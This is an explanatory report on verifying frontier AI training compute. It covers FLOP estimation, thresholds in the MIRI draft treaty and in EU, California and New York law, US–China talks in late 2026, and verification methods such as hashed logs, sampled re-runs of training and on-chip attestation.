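# Auditing frontier AI training compute: verification regimes and what follows a first report

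## What an audit of training compute is, and what exists at the end of 2026

In an audit of training compute, a body outside the developer checks how much computing power ("compute") the developer used to train an AI model and what it used that power for. First, a firm or state gives the auditor a declaration of its chips, data centres and training runs. The auditor compares the declaration with other evidence, such as electricity use, chip sales and computer logs, and then writes a report. The audit mandate is the text that sets the auditor's task, scope, access, reporting duties and term. When states rely on audits to learn whether other states are keeping an agreement, the audits are part of a verification regime, which also includes rules, inspections and technical checks.

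No international audit of training runs was in force on 4 December 2026. There were proposals, some unfinished tools, a dialogue between the United States and China, and domestic arrangements that mostly examined other things.

### Why regulators look at computing power

A regulator outside an AI company has few things to measure. Code and data are hard to track because employees can copy them onto a drive in minutes. The finished model is also hard to check. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to another party. This is one reason the Board looks to chips for verification.

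Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, need enormous amounts of compute to train. By the Board's figures, the amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. The chips sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power, so outsiders can find them. Engineers can measure their speed, memory and connections. A government can also stop a shipment of chips, which it cannot do with an algorithm that anyone can download. The supply chain is also narrow, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

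Some of these reasons are stronger than others. TSMC's position makes it easier to count new chips as they leave the factory, but helps much less with locating them two resales later. The Board itself points out that a developer can rent capacity in another country, which defeats checks that rely on locating chips or tracing their shipment.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that even robust proof that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations would not show whether the limit addresses the risk behind it. With better data and algorithms, developers can train a more capable model on the same chips. So the case for auditing compute is mostly that it directs attention to large training runs, which have produced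 the most capable models and are hard to carry out unnoticed.

### Measuring a training run

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Training runs include pre-training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text; fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples; and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts.

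The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. People often confuse the two, so a mandate has to specify which one applies.

One way to estimate a run's size starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

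Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. The six comes from two steps in training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that recurs in US state laws on AI.

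The formula is an approximation that fits some designs better than others. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should count their active parameters rather than the total. It fits reinforcement learning badly because the model generates long attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and many of them may never be used to update the parameters. An auditor needs to know whether the mandate counts the compute used for these attempts.

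The other estimate starts from the machines:

FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 990 TFLOP/s (990 trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would perform 20,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days.

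The number of chips and days is fairly easy to establish, but utilisation is harder, and the compute estimate is proportional to it. The same run takes 195 days at 30% utilisation and 117 days at 50%. An auditor who knows that 20,000 H100s ran for exactly 146 days, but only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, can only say that the run used between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 also works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumes the wrong number format can be wrong by a factor of two even with the right utilisation figure.

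The two estimates are most useful together, because the first relies on the developer's account of its model and the second on facts about a building. Suppose a developer declares the trillion-parameter run above, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the 20,000 chips were busy for 200 days. At 40% utilisation they would have performed 1.37 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a third more than declared. There are innocent explanations. Utilisation may have been only 29%, the team may have restarted after failures and discarded work, or the software may have repeated part of each calculation to save memory, a common practice that in its fullest form raises the computation performed from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Alternatively, the developer may have trained something else as well. Baker and colleagues call this matching of declared work against total capacity "compute accounting". They treat it as a research problem,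 and duplicated operations are one of the complications they discuss.

Real data centres also hold several kinds of chip, so an auditor needs a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the threshold in a planned US rule at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. This is consistent with an H100's speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,840 TPP per chip and a threshold of 758 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators are already counting compute in much smaller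 amounts than an audit of frontier training would need, though they do so to decide who may use the chips.

### Compute audits, model evaluations and controls audits

An audit of compute establishes how much computing power a developer used and for what, but not what the resulting model can do. Testers assess that in a model evaluation by giving the model tasks and recording how it performs, for instance to find out how far it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A controls audit examines whether the company has the safety procedures it claims to have, whether staff follow them, and who answers to the board when they do not.

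A firm can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it can declare every chip used in its training runs and still release a dangerous model, or have exemplary procedures and still leave a training run out of its declaration.

They do depend on each other, though. An evaluation is worth little if the developer hands over a weaker model than the one it trained, and Baker and colleagues build their scheme around that problem. For declared compute, they want proof that the developer produced its models and outputs as it claims, and separate proof of the evaluation results. For undeclared compute, they want proof that known data centres have no unexplained capacity and that no actor has hidden data centres. Evaluation supplies only one of these four proofs, and the other three largely concern chips and what the chips did. The scheme covers only large-scale use, defined as thousands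 of AI chips over several months. The 20,000-chip run above is well within that definition.

It is harder to audit what compute was used for than how much was used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), with details such as the type of chip, the model and the kind of work. Each company would weight the hours by chip type and publish the share that went to each kind of work in a compute allocation disclosure. In the paper's two illustrative examples, a company uses 66% of its compute for research to make models more capable when it is not slowing down. When it is slowing down, it uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers.

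Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since firms would have strong reasons to mislabel work. They argue that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. An error of that size is small enough to show a broad change in a company's priorities, such as a drop from 66% to 20%, but may be far too large to rule out one forbidden run. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, then for a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents it amounts to 30,000 of them, which at 40% utilisation could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 97 days.

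### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier training, held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Afterwards, both governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a further AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

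Neither measure includes a means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence-policy magazine, made that point before the November meetings and classed both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict, like the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. Such measures can be useful, as when President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the US election. They are also easy to leave. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Unlike an audit, an incident channel lets a government choose what the other side learns. An auditor has a declaration to test and at least some right to see the evidence behind it.

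The November meetings did not change this. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange involves no count of chips. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a new understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

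The understanding covers the use of AI in war, not the training of models. Bessent is the only source for it, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained it ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session planned for November. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

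War on the Rocks doubts that anything stricter is achievable. Great powers have shown little interest in new arms control since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. AI is a general-purpose technology, so cheating is hard to detect, and states do not like to disclose what their systems can do. The objection about disclosure applies most strongly to model evaluations. A count of chips reveals less, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location and capacity of data centres can expose strategic secrets. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse limits partly because they cannot check each other, in which case better verification would make them more willing to accept limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar premise, that verification could widen the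 range of commitments the two countries are willing to make. Nobody has tested this, and better verification will not persuade a government that wants no limits at all.

The UN General Assembly has an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the UN coordinates, national governments enforce and independent evaluators verify. It is still unsettled who would hold the power to enforce.

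US domestic arrangements provide for auditors, but these auditors mainly examine company controls. The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between the government and leading AI firms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". The milestones in that statement cover internal teams, board committees and the monitoring of models' behaviour, and do not mention compute. State laws also deal mainly with companies' safety practices.

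The tools for a stricter regime are mostly unfinished. Baker and colleagues found that states could start using methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, with fairly little preparation, but that the technical methods would remain open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic experts think verification through the chips themselves would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. More recently, David (in Somerville) also judged the technical tools not ready to deploy in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), but disclaimed expertise.

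The most detailed text on how an international regime might work is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its authors call the draft illustrative. The US administration opposes such controls, and President Trump has said the United States is against "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA.

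## Deciding what the audit covers: thresholds, clusters and declarations

Before an auditor can check anything, the mandate has to define what developers and states must count. The unit could be a single training run, a facility full of chips, or all the compute a firm owns or rents.

Most proposals aim to prevent the creation of a dangerous model, and a limit on training runs targets this most directly. But a run is hard to observe because it is an activity that can stop and restart, move between buildings, or build on an earlier run. Inspectors can visit a facility and count its chips, but from the count they can learn only what the owner could have trained there. A firm's total compute can reveal that chips are missing from its declarations, and compute allocation disclosures start from that total. But a firm with a very large total may be using most of it to serve customers.

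MIRI's draft treaty, which limits both training runs and facilities, has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a new international agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same thresholds but would put the United States and China in charge. Both present their numbers as best guesses.

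### The two limits in the MIRI draft

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start, and runs below 10²² need no oversight. The limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial pre-training. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty also counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these openly, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

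The second limit applies to chips. Any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s must be in a facility declared to the treaty body and open to monitoring. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in one building would be over the limit.

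The limit on clusters determines how long someone would need to break the limit on runs using unmonitored chips. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gives these times:

| Line in the MIRI draft | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in advance | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10²³ FLOP | 6 months |
| Ban on any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |

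Scher and colleagues say 10²² FLOP would take about one week, which is correct if the chips run at their full theoretical speed. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so all three times would halve for a run that uses 8-bit numbers.

The cluster limit protects the main ban fairly well, since few developers would wait five years for a model. It gives the post-training ban much less protection, because a determined group might well wait six months. The reporting threshold depends almost entirely on honesty. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly because hobbyists would not reach it by accident, but a group could reach it deliberately in under three weeks on chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

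### Where other drafts and laws draw the line

Other proposals for international agreements set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several of them, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Both would require licenses for large training runs, ban the largest and limit computing speed. The table puts them beside the MIRI draft and three laws. The figures for the laws come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026.

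| Text | Duties begin | Ban begins | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP (basic), 10²⁵ (full) | None | The EU's AI Office can add smaller models |
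| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Most duties require revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Revenue above $500 million |

The same calculation shows how well each proposal's limits on clusters and training runs fit together. In *A Narrow Path*, the largest cluster that needs no licence runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would take nearly eight years to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which a run needs a licence. *Keep the Future Human* allows a cluster ten times as fast, which would take about 290 days. The MIRI draft has the strictest limits of the three, but its reporting threshold is so low that the largest unmonitored cluster could reach it in 18 days. Preventing this would mean monitoring even smaller groups of chips.

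There is little agreement on where to set the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, whose thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti co-wrote the 10²¹ proposal in 2023, but his later plan starts licensing at 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold must submit to audits and stop if the risk is unacceptable. They leave the threshold and the method of counting compute to the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

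The compute threshold determines how many developers the auditor has to deal with. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, was tracking three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts are probably too low, because outsiders can estimate compute only for models whose developers reveal enough about them. Similarly, a regulator without its own evidence learns that a model has crossed the threshold only when the developer discloses it.

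The two state laws also exclude some developers who do cross the compute threshold. Under California's revenue test, a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and escape most of the law's duties. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes coverage among the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice.

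Laws and drafts also differ in how they count compute across training runs. SB 53's 10²⁶ FLOP covers pre-training together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The MIRI draft applies its limits to each run, and its definition of a training run has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Read literally, the draft would let a developer do five post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, 4.5 × 10²³ in total, without breaking the 10²³ limit. The developer would still have to report each run, so an auditor could notice the pattern but might have no grounds to object.

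### What developers and states must declare

An auditor needs one declaration of the chips that exist and another for each run, to match the two.

For chips, the MIRI draft gives states 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days. In 90 days, 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixty times the limit for a run, so the register is not enough by itself. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before chips move, and monitoring at the declared sites. Broken chips count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrapped and use them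 elsewhere.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's state must submit the training code and an estimate of total FLOP in advance, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during the run. In the web version, a run counts as approved if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period.

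Scher and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve a medium-sized run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Each government could therefore block the other's runs of this size. The treaty body would also pass information about declared runs to both governments, whereas the agency in the web version keeps that information confidential unless it finds a violation. Sharing the information would give each government more assurance about the other, but companies would have good reason to fear that their methods will reach competitors.

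During a run, the developer reports the changes it makes. The agency may ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities. After the run, it can ask for the finished model.

The draft's article on training lists the FLOP estimated before the run among the things to report, but not the FLOP the run actually used. Another article may require operators of declared facilities to declare their workloads, which could fill the gap. An auditor would want the final figure from the developer, along with the inputs for the estimate based on machines: the number and type of chips, the dates, the number format and the measured utilisation.

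California's law requires much less information about the training itself. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. These help a customer or a safety regulator, but an auditor could not use them to reconstruct a training run. Developers would not have to publish this report for a model they keep for internal use.

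### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Compute is a plausible substitute because of scaling laws, which describe how models tend to improve as developers train them with more compute.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, objects to this reasoning in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the objection, scaling laws are observed patterns, not scientific laws, so compute is a limited guide to risk. Critics who share this view want thresholds that combine several measures, but the alternatives to compute also have problems. Training data quality has no standard measure, and a model's design is hard to express as a number. The number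 of parameters is easy to state, but it is closely correlated with compute and harder to monitor.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that only selects which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations then establish whether those models are dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues accept this and call compute thresholds necessary but imperfect.

This is a good answer for models that are harmless despite their size, since including them only leads to some unnecessary examination. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody examines. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 alarmed many policymakers, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. That is less than half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a twenty-fifth of the one in the state laws. New York's legislators tried to cover such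 cases with a separate rule for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, but dropped it from the final text. CSIS points out that the rule would have missed small models made powerful by any other technique. The EU's AI Office can deal with a model like R1 more directly, by designating it individually.

The filter argument also does not justify the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since a ban leaves nothing to examine. Scher and colleagues instead defend the ban on the grounds that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. How persuasive this is depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

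Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and 16 unmonitored H100s could complete the run in about 200 days instead of five years. After a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction on its own. To address this, the MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

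For reinforcement learning, the compute total depends on whether the mandate counts generating the model's attempts at tasks. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 400 billion tokens of attempts. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10²² FLOP. The developer then trains the model on the best tenth of the attempts at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which takes another 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. If generating the attempts counts, the run totals 1.04 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the MIRI draft's limit for post-training, and the draft would ban it. If it doesn't count, the run uses less than a quarter of the limit. The draft names reinforcement learning as a form of training but does not specify whether generating the attempts counts.

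Developers can also spread training over many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days, if slow connections between them did not reduce utilisation. In practice they would, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. The draft's definition covers such a network, because the owner has linked the chips to work together. But the network would be hard to notice, because each site looks like a small installation that nobody has to declare. Scher and colleagues add a limit on a cluster's total memory, equal to that of 16 H100s, which makes distributed training harder because each site has to hold the model, or its share of it, in memory during training.

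Finally, a count of training compute leaves out the compute used to run the model after training. Since OpenAI's o-series began in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models reason at length before they respond, so the same trained model can do more if its operator uses more compute to run it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include this compute. A limit on clusters helps a little, because it brings chips under monitoring whatever they are used for. But the MIRI draft focuses on training by design. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures.

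### Who can change a threshold, and how fast

If compute needs really fall threefold a year, the interval between threshold revisions matters. A 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil has states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. After a year between meetings, developers would need only a third as much compute for the same capability. Heim and Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months, over which the requirement would fall by about 17%.

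Legislatures and conferences of states are unlikely to keep up that pace, so most proposals delegate the task of revising thresholds. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the international agency can lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. Scholefield and colleagues would give the job to the AI safety institutes. Their treaty needs China as a member, but they report that China had no official institute at the time, only five bodies that together did similar work. The EU AI Act delegates revision to the AI Office. In California, however, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definition of a covered developer by regulation.

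The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure. Its Director-General, the head of the treaty body's technical staff, can change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the web version, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting.

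In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council at first consists only of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either could therefore restore the old threshold after 30 days by refusing to agree to the new one. Suppose the Director-General halves the 10²⁴ FLOP limit because of a new training method, and a company in one of the two countries was about to use the method in a run that the new limit prohibits. That company's government could make the run legal again after a month by withholding its agreement, though it would still need the other government's written approval before training could start.

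## Checking declared training runs

When a developer declares a training run, the auditor has to check whether the chips did the work it described. Baker and colleagues treat this separately from the search for undeclared work. A declared run leaves code, data and saved copies of the model, which an auditor can request and test.

Baker and colleagues' framework has six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network that connects the chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer could verify compliance if states built it in full, so a state that evaded one would still have to evade the rest.

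They call the layers "largely independent". This seems overstated for the taps and the sensors, since both are likely to depend on a computing cluster that rival states trust to analyse secret data, and a flaw in that cluster would weaken both.

### Records that a developer cannot rewrite

Most of the technical methods start from a log. During training, the developer's software saves checkpoints and records the data, code and settings used to get from each checkpoint to the next. An auditor who receives this log months later needs to know that nobody has edited it.

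An auditor can use hashes to check that a checkpoint has not changed since the developer recorded it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. A developer with 10,000 checkpoints can hash each one, then combine the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one remains, called the Merkle root. The developer gives the auditor this root during training. If the auditor later asks for a checkpoint, the developer provides it with the 14 or so other hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already has, the checkpoint is one of the original 10,000.

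The root reveals practically nothing about the model. It also proves very little alone, because a developer can just as easily hash a false log. It is useful because the auditor receives it before choosing what to inspect, so the developer cannot adapt the log to the inspection.

The cryptography is old and takes little compute, but the systems that apply it to training are small. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which an engineer submits a training job to a separate platform, which records hashes during training and produces a signed record. This record is stronger evidence than a log the engineer writes alone. However, the prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, and a frontier developer would have to let another party's platform monitor its most valuable work.

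### Re-running a sample of the work

To test whether the log is true, the auditor can repeat part of the training, a technique researchers call proof-of-learning. The auditor loads one checkpoint, runs the logged code on the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the declared work leads from one checkpoint to the next, and the auditor can count its FLOP directly.

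Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapts this method for inspections between states. In his scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in their memory. Inspectors retrieve the snapshots from a sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a training record that explains them. This ties the record to physical chips, whereas checking the developer's own checkpoints shows only that the record is internally consistent.

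Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the run, so the auditor checks segments at random. Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false. A single check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*), which is roughly 3/*f*. The table applies this to a declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

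| Share of false segments | False compute | Checks for 95% confidence | Share of run repeated, with 10,000 segments | With 100,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 299 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 10²³ FLOP | 2,995 | 30% | 3% |

The last two rows correspond to the limits in the MIRI draft. If a developer passed off a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP as part of a permitted run of 10²⁶, the auditor would need 299 checks. Finding forbidden post-training of 10²³ FLOP would take ten times as many. The number of checks depends only on the share of the run that is false, not on the run's size, so the audit takes less compute when the segments are shorter.

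Shorter segments need more checkpoints, though. In a common set-up, a checkpoint that allows training to resume takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Ten thousand checkpoints would fill 120 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking researchers' training runs, avoids storing them all by dividing the log into periods. For each period, the researcher commits to the checkpoints with a Merkle root, keeps the segments drawn for checking and deletes the others.

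The same approach would work for the earlier example of 20,000 H100s running for 146 days. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments, it produces about 68 checkpoints a day, totalling 0.8 petabytes. The auditor would draw about two segments each day to reach 299 by the end. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, also at 40% utilisation, could repeat each segment in seven hours and keep up with the run. The amount of computing is therefore manageable, but it is difficult to compare the repeated segments with the originals and to protect the developer's secrets.

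#### Why honest results differ

An honest re-run does not give exactly the same model. Chips round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to hold 100,000,001, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Processors working in parallel add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the differences build up over millions of steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that an auditor who repeats the training and gets a different hash has learned nothing about tampering.

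The auditor could require the developer to fix the order of operations, but this is hard to combine with the optimisations that make large runs fast. The alternative is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the calculated changes to a model's parameters, and accepts differences within the range that experiments have shown to be normal. Short segments also help, because differences have less time to build up.

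Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. According to *SciCheck*, later research found that a dishonest trainer can construct logs that pass proof-of-learning for less than the cost of honest training. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass such checks as an open research problem. The formula above assumes that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check exposes a false segment only half the time, the auditor needs 598 checks at *f* = 1% instead of 299. If a developer has a method that always passes, no number of checks will expose it.

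#### What re-running reveals

Re-running a segment requires the model, the code and some of the training data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose doing this work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". Neither the United States nor China would readily send a frontier model to a data centre that the other helped to equip.

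A domestic audit is easier than an international one because one government can license the auditor and punish leaks. A company could let an auditor re-run segments of training on the company's premises today if both accepted an imperfect comparison with the original results. The auditor would have to trust the company's machines, which an international auditor could not do.

### Evidence from the chips

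Some chips already have security features that could produce evidence while the chips are running. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved signature. Confidential Computing runs a program in a protected area and issues a signed statement identifying the code. An auditor who trusts the signature can learn which program ran without seeing the model or the data.

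Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Companies already use versions of these features for ordinary cybersecurity, where the chip's owner wants to keep intruders out. In arms control, the owner may be the one cheating, and a state can keep the chip in a laboratory for months while it tries to extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign its statements. Anyone who has the key can sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

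Chinese officials would also have to accept statements signed by an American company's chips, and could reasonably suspect that the chips contain a backdoor. Baker and colleagues therefore want open chip designs and ways to compare finished chips with them. States might have to replace chips that fail this test. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* calls signed statements from hardware promising but says they do not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

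The same hardware could also control training directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals in which a large run starts only after every party to an agreement has approved it cryptographically. This would prevent violations rather than only detect them, as an audit does, but it would also let one government stop another's research. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

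### Network traffic and power use

Taps and sensors sit outside the chip, so states could fit them to existing data centres. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, and a separate device checks whether the data match the declared work. If the analysis were good enough, it could show that a cluster ran only what the developer declared, but Baker and colleagues regard that analysis as an unsolved problem.

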